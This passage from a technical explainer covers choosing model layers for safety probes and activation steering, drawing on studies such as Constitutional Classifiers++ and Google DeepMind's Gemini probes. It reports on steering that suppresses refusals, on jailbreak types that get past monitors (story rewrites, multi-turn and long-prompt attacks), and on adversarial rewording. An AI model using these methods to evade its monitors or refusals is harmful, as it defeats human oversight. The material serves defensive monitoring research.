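| 16 | 0.989 | 63% |
| 17 | 0.990 | 62% |
| 18 | 0.990 | 62% |
| 27 | 0.994 | 41% |

A monitor at layer 27 has the highest AUROC on familiar prompts but catches the fewest new ones. A monitor at layer 11 catches the most new prompts, but monitors at neighboring layers do much worse. Layer 11's advantage over its neighbors is probably due to chance, because each catch rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and layer 12 receives nearly everything that layer 11 passes on.

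A simple correction is to average each layer's score with those of its two neighbors. Layer 11 then drops to 57.0 percent, while layers 16 and 17 get 62.0 and 62.3 percent. Either layer 16 or 17 is a sensible choice, since the gap between them is too small to matter.

### Choosing a layer for an intervention

The search for a steering layer takes longer, because the model has to write text at every setting:

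1. Estimate a direction at each candidate layer, ideally by more than one method, since a poor direction can make a good layer look bad.
2. Steer one layer at a time at several strengths, and match the strengths across layers.
3. Repeat each setting with several random vectors of the same length.
4. Have the model write full answers to new prompts, and judge the behavior in those answers.
5. Discard any setting that damages the model's ordinary output.
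6. Among the settings that clearly beat the random vectors, choose one whose neighbors also work, and test it again on fresh prompts.

The last test is necessary because a sweep tries many settings, and the best score will usually overstate how well that setting works. In a 32-layer model, the search by Siu and colleagues covers about nine layers. For methods that add a vector, they tried six nonzero strengths at each layer, which makes about 54 settings.

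For the fifth step, Siu and colleagues used a limit on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If p(t) is the unmodified model's probability for the next token t, and q(t) is the steered model's, then

KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The result is zero if steering changes nothing. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the unmodified model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If steering changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the KL divergence is about 0.09. If it changes them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.18.

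Siu and colleagues discarded every setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a limit they took from Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal. Without the limit, their search found settings that steered refusal and hallucination more strongly, but side effects on other safety behaviors often more than doubled.

A setting can pass this check and still produce bad answers. The check covers only the first token of the answer, so the text may become incoherent a few sentences later. The average can also hide rare failures. If the divergence is 0.02 on 95 prompts and 1.0 on the other five, the average is still only about 0.07. An engineer should also look at the worst prompts and read some complete answers.

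An intervention of the same proportional strength tends to disturb a model more in later layers, so the engineer can also use KL divergence to match strengths across layers. The engineer can increase the strength at each layer until the divergence reaches the same value, say 0.05, and then compare the effects on behavior.

Steering only on relevant prompts can also limit side effects. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which compares a prompt's activations with a stored vector and intervenes only if they are similar enough. For refusal, this matched the strong effect of the search without a KL limit, while side effects stayed close to those of the search with one. It did poorly for bias because prompts about bias resembled ordinary instructions, so the system intervened too often. The check that triggers steering is a detector, so its layer should come from the search for monitors.

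### Selective Steering

Some methods pick layers from activations alone to avoid a full sweep. For example, Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile can help screen layers when the goal is a particular next word. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) propose a rule that they tested on refusal. Calibration takes about two minutes on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model.

They compute a difference of means at every layer and keep the direction v that is most similar, on average, to all the others. At each layer, they then project the average harmful activation and the average harmless one onto v, and they steer only the layers where

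(μ_harmful · v) × (μ_harmless · v) < 0

This holds when the two averages lie on opposite sides of zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, both averages were near zero in the early layers, moved to opposite sides in the middle layers, and came somewhat closer together in the late layers.

The method rotates the activation within a plane that contains v. Unlike adding a vector, this leaves the activation's length unchanged. To test the rule, Dang and Ngo applied the same rotation to different sets of layers and counted harmful answers to 104 harmful prompts. A higher count means steering overcame more refusals.

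| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Second half | 4% | 0% | 24% |
| Random half | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| All | 31% | 55% | 28% |
| Layers with opposite signs | 74% | 85% | 68% |

The differences are large, but the comparison is biased toward the proposed rule. Dang and Ngo picked the rotation angle that worked best for the opposite-sign layers and used it for all the other sets. Those sets might have done better at other angles. Dang and Ngo also compared only sets of layers, so we can't tell whether one well-chosen layer would have been enough. Steering a random half of the layers did almost nothing, even though it should include about half of the opposite-sign layers. This particular rotation may work only when it covers most of them.

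Steering every layer also shows why someone has to read the outputs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it eliminated refusals, and one automatic classifier rated 98 percent of the answers unsafe, but the classifier used for the table rated only 31 percent harmful. Dang and Ngo read the outputs and found that the first classifier tended to flag incoherent or repetitive text as unsafe.

Choosing the layers was not enough by itself. When Dang and Ngo applied an older rotation method to the same opposite-sign layers, at most 3 percent of answers were harmful. They argue that the older method fails because it changes the length of the activations, but their formula for it does not support this. The method replaces the part of the activation in the plane with a vector of equal length at a chosen angle. With an angle of zero, for example, (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and both have length 5.

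The older method uses the angle to set a single direction within the plane for every activation, while the newer one rotates each activation by that angle. Dang and Ngo used the same angle for both, so the older method may have failed because the angle was wrong for it.

Another weakness of the rule is that it depends on where zero falls. Suppose the two averages project to 5 and 1 at one layer, and to 0.1 and −0.1 at another. They are 20 times as far apart at the first layer, but the rule selects only the second. That may be reasonable for a rotation, which turns activations around zero. The rule is harder to justify for steering by addition, because the position of zero doesn't affect the size or direction of the added vector.

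### When users word things differently

A layer chosen on tidy prompts may not be the best for the prompts users write. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested this in five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They steered the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness, and reworded the questions with synonyms, misspellings and substitute words from another language model.

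They chose layers with LayerNavigator, an existing tool that gives each layer a score for how well its activations separate the two classes and how consistently pairs of examples differ in the same direction. They then reworded the examples, estimated new steering vectors and ran the tool again. They also steered every layer to find the one that actually worked best. These are the results for difference-of-means vectors in Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, averaged over the three kinds of rewording:

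| Trait | Movement of the chosen layer | Distance from the best layer, clean prompts | Distance from the best layer, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a religion | 0.7 layers | 1 layer | 8.7 layers |
| Conscientiousness | 3.0 layers | 1 layer | 15.0 layers |
| Self-improvement | 5.0 layers | 2 layers | 17.0 layers |

For the religion questions, the layer the tool chose hardly changed, but its distance from the best layer grew by almost eight layers, so the best layer must have moved by about seven layers or more. A selection method can look stable because it fails to track changes in the best layer.

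The chosen layer moved much further with some other vectors. When Le and Le used principal components instead of differences of means, it moved by an average of 20 layers for two traits in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48.

This test was harsher than one using ordinary typing errors. For each prompt, a program searched for a rewording that would defeat the steering and stopped once the probability of the intended answer fell below 0.3. The probabilities of around 0.25 that Le and Le report after rewording therefore largely reflect the stopping rule. If the search left steering weak at every layer, chance would also have more influence on which layer performed best.

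LayerNavigator sometimes chose a layer far from the best one, even on clean prompts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, its choice for conscientiousness with difference-of-means vectors was 23 layers away. The tool scores how activations are arranged rather than the effect of changing them, so it can fail for the same reason that probe accuracy can.

Estimating the vectors from reworded examples restored some of the steering effect in the medium and large models, mostly without hurting performance on clean prompts. But LayerNavigator often did not pick the layer where the new vectors worked best. It is safer to include rewordings and misspellings in the sweep and choose a layer that works acceptably on both clean and altered prompts.

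### Reading several layers

Reading more than one layer can help even when detection scores are nearly flat across the middle of a network, because two equally accurate probes can make different mistakes. If each probe misses 20 percent of harmful requests and the misses are independent, only 4 percent get past both. The second probe adds nothing if it misses the same requests as the first.

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained a small nonlinear probe at every layer of Llama and Qwen models and tested the probes on harmful prompts altered in 16 ways, such as by claiming that the request was fictional. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes at early layers usually detected prompts with text added at the start, but probes at late layers often missed them. When text was added at the end, most misses occurred in the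 middle layers. No layer's probe reliably detected harmful prompts under every kind of alteration.

These blind spots may partly reflect how the probes were built. Liu and colleagues trained them to distinguish prompts for sexual images from descriptions of scenes at home, a narrow idea of harm. They also counted detections at a fixed threshold, so an added sentence might have pushed a layer's scores below it without removing the information.

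One method for choosing layers that complement one another first keeps those whose probes have a high AUROC. It then lists each layer's average scores on the different kinds of altered prompt. It starts with the most accurate layer and adds another only if its list is not too similar to that of any layer already chosen. Suppose layer A scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) on three kinds of prompt, layer B scores (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) and layer C scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). The cosine similarity is 0.99 between A and B but 0.61 between A and C. After choosing A, the method would skip B and add C.

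This procedure selected five to eight layers per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. A classifier that reads the selected layers together correctly classified 91 percent of a jailbreak collection, compared with about 67 to 72 percent for three other detectors that use a model's internal state. Those detectors also differ from this classifier in other ways, so the result does not isolate the value of reading several layers. On a broader collection, the combined classifier's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model. Reading several layers gave more protection than reading one against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

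Evidence from a much larger model comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who trained a linear probe to monitor Claude Sonnet 4. It reads the activations from all L layers at once:

score = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_L·h_L + b

A probe that read every layer was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against this probe. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

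Earlier work at Anthropic found that probes performed well at nearly every depth, so the gain more likely comes from different layers carrying somewhat different evidence than from one exceptional layer. However, the attacks came from an existing collection, and the people who wrote them were not trying to evade this probe.

Sim and Park separate the effect of using more layers from the effect of changing the probe. One of their detectors applies logistic regression at every layer and combines the scores, so it can be compared directly with logistic regression at the best single layer. Another combines difference-of-means scores from all layers.

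| Detector | AUROC, familiar collections | Caught at 3% false alarms | AUROC, collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.941 | 56% | 0.842 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.954 | 64% | 0.889 |
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.911 | 47% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64% | 0.898 |

Logistic regression did better on every measure when it read all layers instead of one, and it improved most on new collections. That improvement might be smaller if the single layer were chosen for its performance on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, the difference-of-means detector did worse with all layers than logistic regression did with one, so the detector that read more layers was not always better.

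Geometry-Lite reduces each layer's activation to three margins, numbers that show how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side. The first compares the activation's distances to the average safe and unsafe activations, the second compares its distances to nearby training examples of each class, and the third is a logistic regression score. Geometry-Lite then uses 13 numbers to summarize how each margin varies with depth, such as the lowest margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. A final logistic regression uses all 39 numbers.

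The position of the margins mattered much more than how they changed from layer to layer. Position features alone gave an AUROC of 0.954, almost the same as the full method, while features describing movement towards the unsafe side gave 0.900. A monitor therefore gains little from tracking a prompt's path through the network, beyond checking how consistently the layers place it on the unsafe side.

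The results on new collections also depended on how the detector read each layer. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, difference-of-means scores from all layers reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.799 for logistic regression from all layers. On the three hardest collections, a version of Geometry-Lite that used only distances to the class averages caught 38 percent of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, while the full version caught 29 percent. Both missed most of the harmful prompts, so reading more layers does not remove the need for varied training data.

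### Steering several layers

Steering several layers also increases the total push, so it is hard to compare with steering one layer. If an engineer adds the vector d at four layers, the residual stream gains 4d, apart from whatever the layers do in response. Wang and colleagues steered emotion at four layers with the full strength at each, so some of the method's advantage may have come from the larger total. A fairer test would divide the push among the layers, or adjust the strength until the KL divergence is the same as for one layer.

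Steering at more layers can also cause more damage, though the method matters too. Dang and Ngo tested steered models on 100 school-level math problems. The older rotation method, applied at every layer, reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 88 percent to zero. A variant that also covers every layer, but rotates only activations already pointing along v, left accuracy at 85 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, however, that variant cut accuracy from 70 to 8 percent, while Selective Steering, which used only the opposite-sign layers, left it at 69 percent.

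Siu and colleagues divided each method's effectiveness by its side effects, so a higher ratio means a better trade-off. For suppressing refusal, replacing a direction's component at one layer scored 7.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.7 in Qwen2.5-7B, while removing the direction at every layer scored 6.7 and 4.6. For bias, the every-layer method did better, scoring 5.6 and 6.9 compared with 4.2 and 2.2 for the one-layer method. The methods also differ in what they put in place of the removed component, so we cannot tell from these ratios how many layers are best.

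An engineer can reasonably start with the best single layer and add neighboring layers one at a time, reducing the strength at each layer to keep the KL divergence constant. An added layer is worth keeping only if it strengthens the intended behavior in full answers to new prompts without worsening results on the other safety tests.

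## What do different depths cost in a deployed system?

Reading a layer takes very little computation at any depth. Depth matters more for timing, because a detector in a late layer produces its result after the layers an engineer might want to steer have run. The systems that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described avoid this problem because they do not steer. They use probes to decide which exchanges need a closer look.

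### What a probe costs

The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. The Constitutional Classifiers++ paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives figures for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Reading one layer instead of 46 would reduce the probe's computation further, but the saving is too small to affect the choice of layer.

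In a 2025 study of bioweapons prompts, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with a method that uses more computation, retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. The copy processes the prompt followed by a question about whether the prompt is harmful, while the original layer still generates the model's answers. The table shows how much computation each detector adds, as a share of the monitored model's own, and how much was used by a separate classifier that performed about as well.

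| Detector | Added computation | Cost of a comparable separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on every token, with a running average | 0.1% | 2% to 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | 2% to 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | 25% |

The first and last figures for added computation are illustrative, since the real ones depend on details Anthropic keeps confidential. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. The added question can also delay the answer, because the model has to process the question first.

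A cheap detector can screen traffic for an expensive one, an arrangement called a cascade. If the first detector costs C_1, the second costs C_2, and the first passes on a fraction f of harmless prompts, the average cost is

C_total = C_1 + f·C_2

Suppose the second detector uses as much compute as the monitored model, and the monitoring budget is 5 percent of that. With the running-average probe as the first stage, the system can send 4.9 percent of harmless prompts to the second detector, compared with only 0.75 percent with the retrained layer. This explains why the probe was the better first stage on budgets below 5 percent, even though the retrained layer was the better detector. Using either as the first stage reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

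A weakness of cascades is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. Scores on fixed tests may also overstate how well any of these detectors would perform against attackers who adapt to them.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a single layer halfway through the network. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini, but the error rates below come from test datasets, not live use.

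Long prompts caused the most trouble. Averaging scores over all tokens hides a short request in a long document. If 20 tokens score 10 and the other 899,980 score −1, the average is still about −1. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages, here 10. The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

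| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
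| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language models using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperformed every language model. But the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much, so a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable.

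Combining the probe with Flash worked best. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below one threshold and as an attack if it is above another, and it sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave the lowest error. A cascade that cost a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

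Reading one layer also made the probes easier to develop, because Kramár and colleagues could save the activations to disk and reuse them for each new probe design. Saving 46 layers would take 46 times the space. Even with one layer, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. They did not test probes that read every layer, and they monitored only what users sent, not what Gemini wrote.

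### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system monitors the answer as well as the prompt. A linear probe scores each token while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The table compares the system with three earlier designs.

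| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic flagged | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then the larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The paper's headline 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the single classifier, the most expensive earlier design. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation.

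The best test of the probe itself is the comparison with the two-classifier cascade, where it cuts compute eightfold. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed 10 percent of traffic on to it, so the cascade averaged 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the larger classifier's compute. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, for an average of 0.055.

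The new system's jailbreak rate is weak evidence that it is harder to break. Testers counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found 1.7 on average at the two-classifier cascade's rate, so chance could easily explain the difference. The tests also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

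### When the detector comes after the steering layers

For any one token, the layers run in order, so a detector at a late layer cannot trigger a change at an earlier layer in the same pass. This is a problem for high-stakes awareness in Llama-3.1-8B, where Bajwa and Poesio found that detection worked best at layer 20 of 32 and steering at layers 6 to 10.

One solution is to save the output of layer 5, numbering the layers from 1, and rerun the model from layer 6 with steering switched on if the probe at layer 20 raises an alarm. Layers 6 to 20 would then run twice, which adds 15/32, or 47 percent, to the compute needed to read the prompt. The system would also have to replace the keys and values those layers had cached for later tokens. If it could not stop partway through a pass, it would have to finish and then repeat layers 6 to 32, adding 84 percent.

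Stopping at layer 20 instead skips the last 12 of 32 layers, which saves 38 percent of the compute for reading the prompt and all of the compute for generating the answer. But going back and stopping change the compute only for flagged prompts. If the probe flags one prompt in 100, and prompts are equally long, going back adds 0.47 percent to the average compute for reading prompts and stopping saves 0.38 percent, so neither amount is large enough to settle the choice.

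The system could also steer only the tokens that come after the prompt. This repeats no work, but every new token still attends to the prompt's unsteered activations. How much that matters seems to depend on the model and the intervention. Steering each token of the answer was enough to restore most refusals in Sarvam-30B, while changes made during prompt processing had more effect in FlexiDepth.

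The model chooses the first token of the answer at the end of the prompt pass, before steering begins. If that token is "Sure", the answer may be hard to steer toward a refusal. Rerunning only the last token of the prompt with steering would fix this, and for a 1,000-token prompt it would take roughly a thousandth of the work of rerunning the whole prompt.

The remaining option is to detect at an earlier layer and accept more errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe ranked about 11 percent of pairs wrongly at layer 4 and 4 percent at layer 14. The increase in errors could be larger or smaller for high-stakes awareness.

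### Steering triggered by a detector

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, act only on later tokens. Their method, CAST, uses one vector c to recognize a kind of prompt and another, v, to change the behavior:

h becomes h + f·α·v

Here f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto c and compares it with a threshold. It does this once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds v in every later pass, so the steering layers can come before or after the layer used for the check.

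In Hermes 2 Pro, a 32-layer model, the check for conditional steering took place at layer 7. Without steering, the model refused 19 percent of harmful prompts and 1 percent of harmless ones. Constant steering raised these rates to 98 and 92 percent, while conditional steering raised them to 83 and 2.4 percent. Across seven models, conditional steering kept refusals of harmless prompts below 7 percent. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from two different collections, which were also used to build the condition vector, so the check may have relied partly on writing style.

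D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, avoid the order problem by detecting and steering at the same layer. Their method, MARS, is for models that handle images and video as well as text. Pictures tend to push activations along the refusal direction whether or not they are harmful, so MARS first subtracts the average activation for randomly colored images. With h_c for the result and d for the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, it computes

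s = max(0, h_c·d)·d

If h_c·d is zero or negative, s is zero and the model runs as usual. Otherwise, MARS rescales s so its length equals the distance from h_c to the nearer of two reference points, the average activation for accepted text prompts and the average for refused ones. It then adds the rescaled s to the activation. During generation, MARS steers only the first token.

Because of the rescaling, the size of the push hardly depends on how strongly the detector responded. If the nearer reference point is 6 units away, an activation gets a push of length 6 whether h_c·d is 0.1 or 5. A harmless image whose h_c·d is barely above zero therefore gets the full push.

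Monitoring and steering at the same layer needs no second pass, but that layer must then work well for both. MARS picks the layer by how consistently and clearly its activations separate safe from unsafe text. None of the three selection scores measures how steering there affects the model's answers.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether steering adds anything once a detector has flagged a prompt. Their gate scores each prompt once with a linear probe and adds the refusal direction throughout the answer if the score is high enough. They did not rescore at each token because the text after a flagged prompt also tends to score as harmful, which would keep triggering the gate.

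In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a gate that applied steering only when a detector fired cut the success rate of one common type of attack from 98 to 5 percent. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts stayed at 12 percent, compared with 86 percent under constant steering. But a much simpler rule, sending a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired, worked just as well, so the detector made the system selective and the steering added no protection. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the gate refused 46.3 percent and the fixed rule 47.5 percent.

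A detector can't compensate for a bad steering direction. When Bosco and Srinivasan ran their own version of CAST on Falcon-Mamba, only about one in ten of the model's answers to harmful prompts was coherent. They attributed this to the steering direction, which came from the residual stream.

### When steering is better than stopping

If the desired result is a refusal, steering is unlikely to work better than a fixed message. With a fixed message, the system refuses every flagged prompt, whereas steering sometimes fails and can garble the text. Steering could do better only on false alarms, where the model might still give a useful answer.

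Suppose a detector flags 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and steering makes the model refuse 90 of the harmful ones and 60 of the harmless ones. Compared with a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt, steering lets the model answer 40 harmless prompts but also 10 harmful ones. Raising the detector's threshold would also let some of both through, so steering is worthwhile only if it lets through more harmless prompts per harmful one than a higher threshold would. Bosco and Srinivasan's figures give little evidence that it does.

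Steering is easier to justify when no fixed message would give the user what they need. If a monitor detects that a model is about to lie, blocking the answer prevents the lie but does not provide the truth. A steered model might provide it, but there is still little evidence that steering can make a model honest when it has a reason to lie. Steering can also make a model more willing to answer. Lee and colleagues subtracted the refusal vector for chosen kinds of prompt, which could help a medical service whose model refuses too many health questions.

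### False alarms at scale

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A detector that catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones each day. Blocking every flagged conversation would be unacceptable, but running a second check on each might be acceptable.

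With the rates from Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe would send 550,000 of those conversations to the second stage, and the system would flag 5,000. Because the second stage clears more than 99 percent of the conversations it receives, the probe's threshold can be set low enough that the probe misses few attacks. Even so, at least 4,000 of the 5,000 flags would be wrong, because only 1,000 conversations in this example are harmful.

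He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes often flag harmless biology questions because a few technical words score highly. They trained a probe to average its eight highest-scoring windows of text instead of relying on one or two. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught 35.55 percent more harmful exchanges than strong baselines, even though the baseline's AUROC was already 0.974. Probes also worked consistently better on attention or MLP outputs than on the residual stream, so where a probe reads within a layer can matter as well as which layer it reads.

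### Getting at the activations

The software that runs models in production often doesn't expose their activations. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, doesn't let operators read or change important internal states. Researchers have written add-ons that allow this, but the add-ons have drawbacks that don't show up in laboratory experiments.

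*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes one such add-on. vLLM processes many requests together and checks for cancellations only between steps, so when a probe triggers a stop, the model writes at least one more token. If the system pauses for a probe's result, every request in the batch has to wait. The add-on also can't use CUDA graphs, a common way to speed up a graphics processor by replaying recorded operations. Khatri had not yet measured the slowdown on graphics processors.

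A probe can also receive the wrong activations. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns its MLP output and the rest of the residual stream separately, and the next layer adds them. Code that takes only the first would feed the MLP output to a probe trained on the residual stream. The program wouldn't crash, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

The number of layers monitored starts to matter when activations have to be moved off the graphics processor. In a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, one layer produces about 8 kilobytes per token and all the layers together produce about 262 kilobytes. At 50,000 tokens per second, that is 0.4 gigabytes per second for one layer and 13 gigabytes per second for all of them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that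 exports activations in the background. It slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 percent and live serving by about 6 percent on average. If the data exceed the connection's capacity, the operator has to slow the model down or skip some requests.

Running the probe on the graphics processor avoids most of this traffic, since only the score has to leave. It also suits models whose layers are spread over several machines, because the score of an all-layer linear probe is a sum with one term per layer. Each machine can add up the terms for its own layers and pass on a single number. Going back to steer an earlier layer is much harder in such a system, because the machine that holds layers 6 to 10 may already be working on other requests. Khatri's add-on has been validated only with a single worker process, so it provides no evidence about probing or steering across several machines.

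### Model updates and skipped layers

A text classifier can stay in place when the developer replaces the monitored model, but a probe depends on one particular model's activations. Even if the old probe still fits the new model's activations, it may be less accurate. Khatri notes this risk for any new version of a model.

A probe may lose little accuracy when the new model is only a fine-tuned copy of the one it was trained on. He and colleagues fine-tuned models to communicate in ciphers, then applied probes trained on the original models. The probes still detected harmful intent, with an AUROC of up to 0.9885.

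After an update, the old threshold may need changing even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold allows 0.1 percent false alarms. If an update raises every score by 0.5, false alarms rise to about 0.5 percent. After each update, an engineer should reset the threshold on new harmless traffic, then check how many known attacks the probe still catches and retrain it if the number has fallen. The engineer should also recheck any steering layer.

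In models that skip layers to save computation, the safest places for probes and steering vectors are layers that every token passes through, such as the first 16 layers of FlexiDepth, the model that Li and Harris used for SafeDepth. When a token skips layer 24, its vector in the residual stream passes that layer unchanged. A probe there receives a different kind of vector from those it saw in training if every training token had gone through the layer. A steering vector added inside the skipped layer never reaches the token. If the best steering layer is one that tokens can skip, the engineer can force the model to run it on flagged prompts, which gives up part of the saving in computation.
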